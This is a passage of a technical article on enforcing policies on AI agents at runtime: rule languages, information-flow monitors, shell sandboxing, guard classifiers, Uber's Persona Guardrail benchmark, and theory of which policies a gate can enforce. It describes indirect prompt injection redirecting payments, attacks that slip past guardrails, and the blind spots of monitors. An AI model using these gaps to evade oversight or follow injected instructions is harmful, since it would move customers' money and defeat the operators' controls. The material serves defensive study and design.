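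Yu and colleagues caught the faulty ban by replaying the rules over recorded conversations from an agent without the gate. The ban would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that the benchmark scored as successful. A rule that blocks nearly all successful work is probably wrong, and replaying recorded conversations can find such a rule without a language model.

Replay is less useful for finding missing rules. Of the 40 violations that got past the retail gate, 21 fell under two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules. One of those clauses governs where a refund may go, which the coffee-machine retailer would want to enforce. The checks also examine rules one at a time, so two rules can each pass even if each blocks the action needed to satisfy the other.

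Even a correct rule can stop an agent from completing legitimate tasks. On the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, the gate refused every payment to the attacker's account in 288 trials. In 8 of them the agent instead diverted a payment to someone already in the account's history, which the policy allowed. Without an attack, completion of legitimate tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. Elsewhere in AgentDojo the drop reached 76 percentage points, because many legitimate tasks there require the agent to act on a name or address it finds in a document. A rule that allows only what the user has named blocks those tasks as it would an attack.

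In Progent, a language model writes a new policy for each task, based on the user's request instead of a company document. The policy restricts tool names and arguments. When Yu and colleagues ran Progent on the same banking tasks, attacks succeeded 5.6% of the time, against 46.5% with no defence, and completion of legitimate tasks fell to 62.5%. Most of the successful attacks involved requests that don't name the recipient, such as paying a bill "like last month", so a policy based on the request can't restrict the recipient. Yu and colleagues were testing a competitor, and they had written the banking policy for their own system, but the explanation is convincing. Company-wide rules can cover details that a customer's request leaves out.

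### Rules that depend on earlier steps

A plain Cedar rule considers one request at a time. It can cap a refund at $500, but it can't require a supervisor's approval first, or notice the fourth refund in an hour. AWS built a second language, Dogwood, for such rules. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. The addition is a clause that can search the record of what the agent has already done. Adapted to the retailer, one of AWS's examples requires approval for larger refunds:

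```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"process_refund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount > 500 }
unless temporal {
  formerly within 30m Action::"ask_supervisor"::response {
    input.orderId: context.input.orderId,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

The rule blocks any refund over $500 unless a supervisor approved one for the same order in the past 30 minutes. The order numbers must match so that an approval to refund one customer's coffee machine doesn't cover another customer's. The word `response` refers to the supervisor's answer, so the agent's request for approval doesn't satisfy the rule.

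Suppose the retailer adds this rule alongside John's original `permit`, and a supervisor approves a $620 refund. Cedar still denies the refund. The approval means the `forbid` no longer applies, but an exception to a `forbid` doesn't grant permission, and John's `permit` covers only amounts under $500. The retailer also needs a `permit` for larger refunds. This is easy to get wrong because in ordinary English "not without approval" strongly suggests "yes, with approval".

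Checking the history can also fix the weakness in the 90-day rule. The retailer could give the agent a tool that looks up an order and reports whether it is still within the returns period, then allow a refund only after the tool has confirmed that the order is. That fact would then come from the order system, and the model could not alter it.

When an agent makes several calls at once, a spending cap can fail if the rule counts only completed calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes AWS's example of three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 each under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished when the rule is checked. A rule that adds up requests denies the third, which would bring the total to $6,000. The two versions differ by one word, and the right choice depends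 on the rule's purpose: a rule that requires approval should count completed approvals, since a request for approval isn't enough.

Dogwood also limits each condition to the past 24 hours of a single session, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. A session is a series of calls that share an identifier, and each new session starts with an empty record. The retailer therefore can't use Dogwood to limit each customer to two refunds a month, and its payment system would have to keep that count.

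The largest drawback of conditions about history is that Cedar's analysis tools don't work on them. According to InfoQ, this is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language instead of changing Cedar. A retailer that adds such rules can no longer use a program to prove what its whole set of policies permits, which is a good reason to use plain Cedar wherever a single request contains enough information to decide.

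### Following information between agents

Some rules depend on where information came from. Suppose the retailer's chat agent reads an internal fraud note and passes a summary to a second agent, which emails the customer. The second agent never opened the note, so its history contains only the first agent's message.

Palumbo and colleagues built their monitor, FORGE, for cases like this. It records messages, tool calls and tool results from all the agents as events, and links two events whenever the earlier one may have influenced the later one. The email is linked to the summary, and the summary to the fraud note. Before an agent acts, the monitor checks the action against rules in Datalog, a language that computer scientists originally developed for querying databases. A simplified policy looks like this:

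```
Secret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
Secret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Secret(y).
Deny(a)   :- ExternalSend(a), Untrusted(a), Secret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". The first line marks any sensitive input as secret. The second marks an event as secret if it depends on another secret event. Because this rule refers to itself, it follows a chain of dependencies of any length. A similar pair of rules, omitted here, tracks untrusted material such as a stranger's document. The last line blocks a message to an outsider if the message depends on both secret and untrusted material. An agent can still email a summary of a public document, even one written by a stranger.

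Self-reference of this kind can make a program run forever, but Datalog always finishes on a finite set of facts and gives a single answer. Rego, which also descends from Datalog, doesn't allow self-reference.

The monitor tracks possible influence because nobody can determine which texts in a model's context actually affected its output. It will therefore block some harmless messages. On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues found that FORGE stopped attacks about as well as information-flow control, an established method that attaches security labels to data, and completed substantially more of the legitimate tasks. Yu and colleagues report that it raised the number of successful trials from 52 of 90 to 88 of 90 on six customer-service tasks, but the tasks were few and selected, so the result may not hold for others.

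FORGE's decisions are also only as reliable as the facts it has. If nobody has labelled the fraud note as sensitive, the rules will let the email through.

### Why a shell is harder to govern

All these rules work best on typed tools, whose arguments have names and fixed types. Many agents, especially those that write software, instead have a shell tool that runs any command on a computer. A policy engine receives every use of it as the same action with one argument, a string of text, with no separate field for the amount, the recipient or the file. Cedar can match parts of the string, but a short command can start a long program whose effects don't appear in the command.

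The retailer can avoid the problem by giving its refund agent a refund tool and no shell. A company with coding agents can't do this. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a command by what it does. In the paper's example, an agent may upload a status report to an outside website but not the company's inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory into it, and runs the same upload command again. The monitor should allow the first upload and block the second, even though the text of the two commands is identical.

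Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back any network traffic. It records the command's requests to the operating system and reduces them to a list of simple actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. If the policy engine approves every action, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise, it discards everything.

Tether also keeps a sensitivity label on every file. When the agent copies the inventory into the report, the report is also labeled sensitive, and a single rule that allows uploads only of public files blocks the second upload. The rule works however many times the data is copied before the upload. When the flow of data is unclear, Tether treats the data as copied. If a program reads one file and then writes another, the second file inherits the first one's label, even if the program copied nothing.

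The policy engine is written in Lean 4, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved, among other things, that the order of the rules doesn't affect the verdict and that a denied action doesn't change the engine's labels. Policy writers can add their own proofs, for instance that no program can reach the network after the agent has read a sensitive file. All these proofs assume that Tether correctly identifies what a command did, which the team could test but not prove.

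The evaluation of Tether used two benchmarks, which in total had 344 runs in which a coding agent attempted something harmful and 1,590 in which it did ordinary work. All runs used the same policy, and only the initial file labels changed. Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% of ordinary runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other.

The scope excludes runs that involve systems Tether can't trace, such as databases and background services, though Tether can detect and block contact with them. It also excludes attacks that break no rule about the flow of data. For example, an agent could put a misleading figure in a public report even though every file has the right label and every upload is permitted. Detecting this would require a monitor that can interpret the report's content.

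## How are rules enforced when they depend on meaning?

Some rules depend on what a text means, so a guardrail can't enforce them by comparing fields. For example, the retailer's agents must not reveal one customer's personal data to another. They must also keep to their jobs, so the refund agent shouldn't give tax advice or help with homework. Guardrails can judge text using pattern matching, trained classifiers, or language models that receive the written policy, and many products combine these methods.

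### Pattern matching

The check that needs the least computation searches for text with a fixed form. Most payment card numbers have 16 digits, the last of which is a checksum computed from the others, so a short program can find them almost instantly. The checksum rules out nine in ten random 16-digit numbers, but if the retailer's order numbers also have 16 digits, the check will still flag about a tenth of them as card numbers.

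Pattern matching can't detect information that has no fixed form. For example, "the family opposite the school who have just had twins" identifies people about as well as an address does.

Engineers can also use patterns to decide which texts to send to a model for a closer check. *Think Before You Act* (2026) introduces JevAct, a system designed to catch agents that give up on a customer too early. A keyword filter picks out messages in which the agent might be giving up, and a model then judges whether it is. The model doesn't have to read every message, but it never receives one that contains none of the keywords.

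### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to assign text to categories. It usually returns a score, and the guardrail blocks the text if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more violations but also blocks more legitimate text.

Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes classifiers that rate violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high in severity. The default threshold is medium. Microsoft's newer guardrail documentation labels these thresholds the wrong way round. It calls the "low" setting "least restrictive", but that setting is the strictest because it flags everything of low severity and above. An administrator should go by the description of what each setting flags rather than its label.

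Scores can also mean different things within one product. According to AWS's *Score definitions*, a violence score of 0.8 means that the text closely matches the definition of violent content, not that the model is 80% sure. But a personal data score does measure the model's confidence that the data is present. If a retailer sets both thresholds to 0.7, the first applies to how closely the text matches a definition and the second to how confident the model is.

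OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* points out that a traditional classifier learns the policy only from examples that people have labelled, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes. If the retailer decided that a postcode on its own no longer counted as personal data, someone would have to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier.

Two systems from 2023 shaped this field. Meta's Llama Guard was a language model trained to label users' messages and a model's replies as safe or unsafe. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that Meta trained and tested each version on one fixed list of harms, with six categories in the first version and 13 in the third. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails was a toolkit for programming "rails", explicit rules for which topics a chatbot may discuss and how a conversation should go. Neither makes it easy to keep forty agents to forty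 different jobs. Llama Guard checks for categories of harm, and giving tax advice isn't one of them, even when it's outside an agent's job. With NeMo Guardrails, developers would have to program rails for every agent, which is a lot of work.

Companies still release guard models with fixed categories. *RePolicy* (2026) lists ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 among them. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured F1 on complete replies from five safety benchmarks. This score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations caught. Llama Guard 3 averaged 81.9%, Llama Guard 4 80.6% and Qwen3Guard 88.5%. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 86.1%, so a small specialised model can judge common harms as well as a much more capable general one.

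### Models that read the policy

Newer guard models receive the policy together with the text they judge. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, Mistral's Shieldstral and DynaGuard, which enforces user-defined policies, all work this way. To change the postcode rule, the retailer would edit a sentence of the policy.

OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which can also be slow and expensive to run. A larger model isn't necessarily more accurate. On an OpenAI moderation benchmark from 2022, the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 score of 82.9%, against 79.8% for GPT-5 with reasoning. On ToxicChat, another benchmark, GPT-5 was ahead by about one point.

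Much of the delay comes from guards writing out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *RealGuard* (2026) tested a guard that keeps its reasoning in the model's internal state and decides in 27 to 57 milliseconds, depending on its size. GuardReasoner, which writes its reasoning out, took 12.6 to 15.7 times as long and was slightly less accurate. If a retailer ran the smallest GuardReasoner at each of the 14 intervention points in the earlier refund example, one after another, the customer would wait an extra five or six seconds.

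A model that judges text has a mild version of the problem with rules in an agent's prompt, because its instructions and the text it is judging are in the same context. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) tested general-purpose models as judges and stated the task in two places to help them tell the instructions from the conversation. The paper's new model, also called Iris Content Guard, still uses the older approach and receives no policy when it runs.

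### Uber's Persona Guardrail

The best-documented attempt to keep agents to their assigned jobs comes from Uber. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that checks users' messages before they reach an agent and the agent's replies before they reach the user.

Each agent has lists of allowed and blocked intents, which are kinds of requests or replies described in ordinary language. The retailer's allowlist for customers might include "ask whether an order qualifies for a refund", and its list for replies might include "explain why a refund was refused". A language model reads the lists and the new message, then produces a single token (a word-like unit of text) that means "allow" or "block".

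Uber drafts an allowlist by having a language model read the agent's code, tools and system prompt and infer the agent's purpose. Developers then add legitimate requests from real traffic. The blocklist contains known kinds of attack and, if the agent's owner wants, topics outside the agent's job. Where the lists overlap, Uber decides which one applies, because conflicting entries make the model less certain.

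The fastest of the other methods Uber tried compared each message with stored examples using embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers. It worked poorly on unfamiliar requests and needed a separate collection of examples for every agent. A classifier trained on particular agents performed worse on new ones. With written intents, the same model can serve every agent.

#### The benchmark

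Pal and colleagues built a benchmark called PAGE (Persona-Aware Guardrail Evaluation). It has 2,180 messages to and from four imaginary agents, which handle office work, Slack, banking and travel. Some messages are legitimate, some are attacks, and some are harmless requests outside the agent's job. The hardest are 288 messages that would be fine for one agent but were sent to another, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking agent.

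The main comparison used 2,000 messages, of which a guardrail should allow 1,004 and block 996. Pal and colleagues gave the model five different descriptions of what each agent may do:

| What the model received | Accuracy | Attacks blocked | Out-of-scope messages blocked | False allows | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 85.7% | 92.6% | 57.3% | 25.0% | 3.7% |
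| Allowlist | 93.2% | 96.8% | 83.3% | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| Refined allowlist | 95.9% | 97.0% | 93.5% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Blocklist only | 71.2% | 87.2% | 14.5% | 49.0% | 8.7% |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 94.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 2.0% | 8.2% |

The false-allow rate is the share of forbidden messages that got through, and the false-block rate is the share of legitimate messages that the model stopped. The team refined the allowlist by studying the first version's mistakes and rewording intents that were too broad or unclear.

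The blocklist's 14.5% is the most useful number in the table. Attacks are similar enough for a list to describe them, but nobody can list everything a banking agent isn't for. A short list of the agent's intended uses excludes everything else without having to name it.

Pal and colleagues conclude that a blocklist adds nothing useful to a good allowlist, but this depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Adding a blocklist more than halved the false allows and more than doubled the false blocks. That trade-off is poor for an agent that answers questions about rides, but it might be good for an agent that moves money. Uber itself keeps a central blocklist of common attacks that applies to all its agents, so it needs to add only one entry when an agent faces a new kind of attack.

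The benchmark makes allowlists look somewhat better than they would in practice, because its labels follow the same allowlists that the guardrail receives, whereas real customers ask for things that nobody thought to list. Most of the messages are also synthetic. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 972 of them but refused to write attacks, so the team generated those mostly from templates.

Overfitting is less of a worry because accuracy rose from 92.4% to 96.0% when the team refined the list on one half of the benchmark and tested it on the other.

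The main comparison leaves out 180 mixed messages, which combine a legitimate request with something forbidden or irrelevant. The guardrail blocked 92.2% of these. Blocking the whole message is sensible if the second part is an attack, but if a customer asked the retailer for a refund and a pancake recipe, the guardrail would probably block the refund request too.

#### Model size and latency

Uber runs Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters that uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, so it is nearly as fast as a much smaller model. In a test on one of Uber's production agents, it approved 99% to 100% of legitimate requests, with a median time of 95 milliseconds. A 3-billion-parameter model took 81 milliseconds but approved only 49% to 67%, too few for the agent to be of much use.

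On a set of generic attacks, the model Uber chose let 15% through, more than any of the four alternatives. A related model let through only 7% and approved at least 96% of legitimate requests, but it was too slow for Uber. Its median response time was 150 milliseconds, and Uber requires 90% of calls to finish within 100 milliseconds because the user has to wait for both the input check and the output check.

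The production system meets that target comfortably. In load tests of 5 to 50 requests a second on one processor, the median call took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% of calls finished within about 61 milliseconds. These figures exclude network and application delays, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier 95 milliseconds. About 93% of the text is identical across requests, so the system can reuse most of its work, and it has to generate only one token per request.

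#### What the guardrail doesn't check

Uber designed the system to defend against a malicious user who can send messages to an agent but can't alter its tools, documents or memory. This threat model excludes indirect prompt injection. The guardrail checks only the first message and the final reply, not the tool calls between them. If instructions hidden in a document led the retailer's agent to issue a refund, the output check might block the agent's message about it, but the agent would already have issued the refund. The guardrail also judges each message without the rest of the conversation.

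The guardrail held up fairly well against direct attacks. Pal and colleagues had several frontier models attack it repeatedly with different amounts of inside knowledge. Knowing the exact list of allowed intents helped attackers most, but even then the guardrail blocked more than 85% of the strongest model's attacks. However, the attacking models often refused to take part, so a determined person might succeed more often.

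### How small error rates add up

An error rate of 3.6% sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare violations are. In PAGE, about half the messages deserved blocking, so only 36 of the refined allowlist's 985 blocks were mistakes. Most customers aren't attacking anyone. Suppose that 1% of a million messages should be blocked, and that the guardrail has the same error rates as in the benchmark:

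| | Should be blocked | Should be allowed |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Guardrail blocks | 9,530 | 35,640 |
| Guardrail allows | 470 | 954,360 |

The guardrail blocks 45,170 messages, but 35,640 of those blocks (about 79%) are mistakes, so a security team that treated every block as an attack would usually be wrong. The guardrail still stops all but 470 of the forbidden messages.

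False blocks also accumulate over a long run. If an agent's work passes through 20 independent checks, each with a false-block rate of 3.6%, about 52% of compliant runs will be blocked at least once (1 − 0.964^20). Real checks are not fully independent. If the same harmless phrase triggers several of them, the false blocks fall on fewer runs, and the share of runs blocked is below 52%. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for agents, warns customers that one blocked step can make a chain of steps fail.

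Both calculations use illustrative rates. Pal and colleagues report that, in production, Uber's system blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and lets through fewer than 2% of forbidden ones. Even at exactly 1% and 2%, half of all blocks would be mistakes if 1% of messages were forbidden, and 18% of compliant runs with 20 checks would be stopped. The system also rejects overly long prompts, which make up 2.1% of the total, without judging their content. The published false-block rate presumably excludes them.

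### Putting a score into an exact rule

An exact rule can use a classifier's score like any other number. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), the policy engine at AWS's gateway can run content guardrails on calls to tools, agents and models, and on their responses. AWS describes a guardrail used this way as an information provider. It supplies a score, and a `permit` or `forbid` rule makes the decision.

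AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* contains an example. A simplified version, which is not valid Cedar, looks like this:

```
forbid any call to this tool
when violence_score(message from user) > 0.7
```

When a request arrives, the gateway sends the user's message to the classifier, puts the returned score into the rule, and blocks the request if the score is above 0.7. The retailer can combine this with exact conditions, for instance by forbidding refunds over $100 if the text in the refund's "reason" field scores high for prompt attacks, but allowing smaller ones.

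The comparison with 0.7 is exact, but the score may vary. In *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, Jinno (2026) reports sending the same violent threat in Japanese four times under a threshold of 0.2, the default for violence. The gateway blocked it three times, and it blocked an equivalent threat in English every time. Analyzing the rule could not have predicted that one of the Japanese requests would get through, because the rule was the same for all four.

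Thresholds can also be misleading because changing one may not change what is blocked. AWS's example lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.65 after a trial period, but AWS defines violence scores of only 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If the gateway uses those scores, both thresholds block only 0.8 and 1.

JevAct applies the same idea to policies with many conditions. A language model first turns the policy into code that checks facts in the tool records, such as dates and amounts, and into yes/no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change. Before the agent changes a record, the code runs and a second model estimates the probability that the answer to each question is "yes". The answer counts as "no" only if that probability is 5% or less. A Boolean rule then combines the results with "and", "or" and "not" to determine whether to flag the call.

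The developers dropped questions that produced confident violations on more than 10% of a tool's calls in development. For airline tasks, they disabled the check for whether the agent gave up too early, because it flagged 26% of hand-offs in conversations that the agent had otherwise handled correctly.

JevAct raised the share of telecom tasks that agents completed in all three attempts by an average of 16.9 percentage points, while the airline results were mixed. It would need to be changed before it could enforce anything, because after two flags the agent's next proposal goes through without a check.

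### Checking a reply as it appears

Chat agents usually stream their replies, so the customer sees the words as the model produces them. A check that needs the whole reply can't finish until the model has produced the last word. Salesforce's *Token Streaming* allows this delay for its check on made-up content, so the verdict comes after the customer has read the text.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In the default mode, the guardrail holds back each piece of the reply until it has scanned it. In the other, the customer gets each piece immediately while the guardrail scans it in the background, and the guardrail blocks the rest of the reply once it finds a violation. AWS doesn't support masking personal data in this second mode, presumably because the data could reach the customer before the guardrail detects it.

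Whoever configures a guardrail also has to decide how much text to scan at a time. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, written for a gateway that calls AWS's guardrails, explains that scanning smaller pieces allows faster enforcement but requires more calls. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* lists a default of 50 characters for AWS's agents, and a piece that short could easily end halfway through an address.

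Gateways differ widely in how they apply output rules to streamed replies, so customers should check a gateway's behaviour before buying it. AWS's policy language has a rule type called `suppressOutput`, which withholds the result of a permitted action. When Jinno added such a rule to a gateway with a streaming model behind it, nothing appeared for about ten seconds and then the whole reply arrived at once. With two other kinds of connection, the gateway blocked streamed replies entirely. TrueFoundry's gateway sends streamed replies without applying its output guardrails.

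Checking a reply repeatedly as it grows also creates more chances for a false alarm. For example, the first half of a warning about a scam can look a lot like instructions for one. On complete replies from Yu, Wang and colleagues' StreamSafe benchmark, Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 95.3%. When the same model checked replies as they grew, it flagged 45.4% of the safe ones at least once.

The team trained its own guard, SentGuard, on both partial and complete replies. While the agent's model writes one sentence, SentGuard checks the text up to the end of the previous one, and the customer sees only text that has passed. Across five benchmarks, it caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. One of the five, StreamSafe, also supplied SentGuard's training data, but SentGuard caught the most unsafe replies within two sentences on the other four as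 well.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard to estimate from a partial reply whether the rest is likely to be harmful. The guard can then stop a reply before the harmful part appears, but it may also stop one that would have been harmless.

Tool calls largely avoid the streaming problem. The harness has to wait for the complete call before executing it, so a check can run on the whole call before, for example, the harness issues a refund.

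## Which policies can a runtime check enforce at all?

A check before a tool call can refuse the call, but it can't make the agent do anything afterwards. A guardrail can therefore enforce "no refund over $500 without approval", but not "the agent eventually confirms every refund by email". A better classifier or a faster gateway doesn't remove this limit. Computer scientists had worked out much of what runtime checks can enforce by 2005, and a 2026 theory extended their results to agents and to checks that sometimes err.

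### Safety properties

A policy is a safety property if every violation can be detected after finitely many steps and no later step can undo it. The term doesn't imply that violations are dangerous. Once the agent issues an unapproved $620 refund, it has broken the policy, whatever it does next. Theorists call the sequence of actions up to that point a bad prefix. The confirmation rule has no bad prefixes, because the agent might still send the email in its next step, however long the customer has waited.

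*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that observe a program's steps and halt it before a violation, as firewalls and Anderson's reference monitor do. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done with other inputs. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties.

A runtime monitor can't enforce some safety properties. One example is "Answer every refund request within 24 hours." The monitor can detect a violation when the time runs out, but it can't prevent one because it can't stop time from passing. But if the limit is a number of program steps, the monitor can prevent a violation by halting the program.

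A safety property can depend on what a program has already done. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, which take one bit of memory. It starts in the state that permits sending and moves to the one that doesn't as soon as the program reads a file.

Information-flow policies are harder to enforce. Whether an internal fraud note influenced an email depends on what the agent would have written if the note had been different, and a monitor observes only one run. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as no email after reading the note, but this blocks some harmless emails. The same tradeoff applies to FORGE and Tether, which track possible influence.

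*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses edit automata, which are monitors that can do more than halt a program. They can hold back an action, let the program continue as if the action had happened, and carry it out later. For example, an edit automaton could hold a payment until the program produces its confirmation, then release both. Edit automata can enforce every reasonable safety property and some policies that aren't safety properties.

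This depends on pretending that an action has happened, which is often impossible for an agent. For example, Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. Pretending to issue a refund would also be risky, since the agent might tell the customer that the money was on its way.

### Three policies for one assistant

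Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out what remains enforceable when actions are irreversible and some checks rely on a fallible judge. The running example is an assistant that can send email and transfer money under three policies:

- It must never email personal data to a recipient who isn't on an approved list.
- It must never transfer more than a fixed amount to any one recipient in a day.
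- After the user revokes its access, it must send nothing more.

The revocation rule needs one bit of memory, while the transfer cap needs a running total for each recipient and day, with the date taken from a trusted clock. If the cap is $500 and the assistant has already sent Ana $300 today, the gate blocks a further $250 but allows $200. A gate can enforce both rules exactly if every transfer and message passes through it.

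A runtime check can enforce only part of the rule on personal data exactly. It can look up a recipient in a list, but deciding whether an email contains personal data requires a judge, with the kinds of error rates that Uber measured. A company could avoid the judge by banning all email to unapproved recipients. That would still enforce the original rule, but it would block every harmless message to a new customer.

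### What a gate can enforce

In Ray's model, a gate receives each proposed action before it happens, along with the history of actions already carried out. The gate must be sound, meaning that the actions it lets through never break the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It must also be transparent, meaning that it never blocks or alters anything in a run that complies. Without transparency the problem would be trivial, because a gate that blocks everything satisfies all three of the assistant's policies.

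Ray's main theorem covers any policy P that permits at least one run:

**P is enforceable ⇔ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π]**

Good(P) is the set of finite action sequences that have not yet broken the policy. RA[T; Π] contains the sets that can be recognised by a machine with a finite number of states, registers for data such as a user's name, and counters such as the totals for Ana and Ben. T specifies the comparisons the machine may make. Π is a fixed list of yes-or-no facts it receives from outside, such as whether an email contains personal data. The theorem assumes these facts are correct. By the theorem, a gate can enforce exactly those safety properties whose violations it can recognise with its memory and the facts it receives.

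One direction of the proof constructs the gate, which runs the machine alongside the agent and refuses any action that would put the machine in a "violated" state. The gate is sound because the executed actions never include a bad prefix, and it is transparent because a compliant run never leads to the "violated" state.

For the other direction, suppose that a gate is sound and transparent but its policy isn't a safety property. Then there is some endless forbidden run whose every finite beginning could still turn into a permitted run. Suppose the actions of this run are proposed to the gate one at a time. At each step, the actions so far, including the proposed one, are also the beginning of some permitted run, in which transparency requires the gate to allow the action. The gate is deterministic and its decisions depend only on the history, so it must allow the action here too. It therefore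 allows the whole forbidden run, which contradicts soundness. The gate also provides the required machine, which runs the gate on a sequence and rejects the sequence if the gate would refuse any step.

This argument requires a small change to Ray's definition of soundness. Under that definition, a run is unsafe only if it has a bad prefix, and the forbidden run has none. The proof works if soundness requires the whole executed run to satisfy the policy, as Ligatti and colleagues define it.

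### Why a gate can't guarantee a confirmation

Ray's counterexample is the policy that every payment is eventually confirmed. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has the same information whether or not the agent will later confirm it. If the gate blocks the payment, it may interfere with a run that would have complied. If it allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the run breaks the policy and the gate can't reverse the payment. Replacing the payment with another action doesn't help, because that also changes a run that would have complied.

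An edit automaton can enforce this policy if the payment can wait, but it cannot enforce a stricter version in which each payment needs its own confirmation. It releases the actions it is holding only when the whole sequence so far complies, so if the agent always starts another payment before confirming the last one, it may never release them. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same problem for a rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens.

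The retailer can turn part of the duty into a safety property by blocking every other action after a refund until the agent has sent the confirmation email, but the agent can still stop without sending it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports the same pattern with a gate that refuses actions and lets the run continue. The remaining failures are omissions, because the gate can block wrong actions but can't make the agent take the right ones. A simpler solution is to have the refund function send the email itself.

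*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's plan before the agent starts, provided the agent first writes that plan as a short program. The software turns the program into a diagram of every path it could take, and a model checker exhaustively searches the diagram for paths that break rules such as "the agent eventually closes every ticket it opens". If it finds one, the agent receives a description of that path and can repair the plan. Schneider's limit doesn't apply, because the checker can use information about future steps.

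This only works if the agent can plan ahead, and even if the plan includes a confirmation email, the mail server may reject that email. The model checker also assumes a loop can stop after any number of rounds, so it can reject a safe plan.

### Policies that nobody can fully analyse

A policy can be easy to enforce one step at a time and still be impossible to analyse in advance. For example, a policy author might want software to determine whether a rule can ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can do this for every policy if the rule language has two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so determining whether a rule can ever block anything would require determining whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which is undecidable.

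The question can be answered if counters only go up and each rule compares a counter with a fixed number. The transfer cap meets both conditions. Its counter never has to be reset because each day gets a new one. An analyst's software needs to consider only one recipient, because the rule treats all recipients alike, and it can treat all totals above the cap as the same. This is a good argument for rule languages that can count but do little else.

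### The error frontier

When a policy depends on a judge, the gate has to trade false allows against false blocks. Suppose that a judge scores 100 emails that break the personal-data rule and 100 that don't:

| Judge's score | Violating emails | Compliant emails |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 5 |
| Medium | 20 | 15 |
| Low | 10 | 80 |

A gate that blocks only high scores has 30% false allows and 5% false blocks. If it also blocks medium scores, false allows fall to 10% and false blocks rise to 20%. It has to block everything to eliminate the remaining false allows.

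The best rule first blocks emails with the scores that are most common among violations relative to compliant emails, then works down until it meets the target for false allows. If the target falls between two scores, the gate can block a random share of the emails at the next score. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that no rule does better. Ray writes roc_I(β) for the lowest false-block rate that any rule can achieve using information I while keeping false allows at or below β. In this example, roc_I(0.10) is 0.20, so no extra layer of software can achieve a lower false-block rate at that limit if it has only the score to work with.

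Better information can reduce both missed violations and false alarms. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, one call followed an instruction from the user and the other followed an instruction from untrusted tool output. A judge that receives only the call cannot tell them apart. When the judges were also told where the instruction came from, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher risk score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 and scored both calls the same in the other 108. A vendor that promises fewer errors of both kinds should be able to identify the new information its check uses, or a model that makes better use of the information.

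### What a conformal certificate guarantees

Conformal risk control is a way to choose the judge's threshold so that the risk of a false allow stays below a target. A team collects n known violations, has the judge score them, and uses the k-th lowest score as the threshold, where

**k = ⌊(n + 1) × δ / H⌋**

Here δ is the share of runs the team allows to contain a missed violation, H is the number of checks in a run, and the brackets mean rounding down. The gate blocks everything that scores at or above the threshold.

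If future violations resemble the collected ones, a new violation's score is equally likely to take any rank among the old scores. The chance that it falls below the threshold is then at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than δ/H. Over H checks, these chances add up to at most δ.

The difficulty is getting enough violations. Suppose a retailer wants at most 5% of runs to contain a missed violation, and each run has H = 20 checks. With 100 known violations, k is 101 × 0.05 / 20, or about 0.25, which rounds down to zero. No threshold meets the target, so the gate blocks everything, which keeps the certificate valid but makes the agent useless. The retailer would need at least 399 violations for k to reach 1. Ray shows that calibrating on whole runs removes the division by H and cuts the minimum to 19 runs, but each run as a whole must then resemble future runs.

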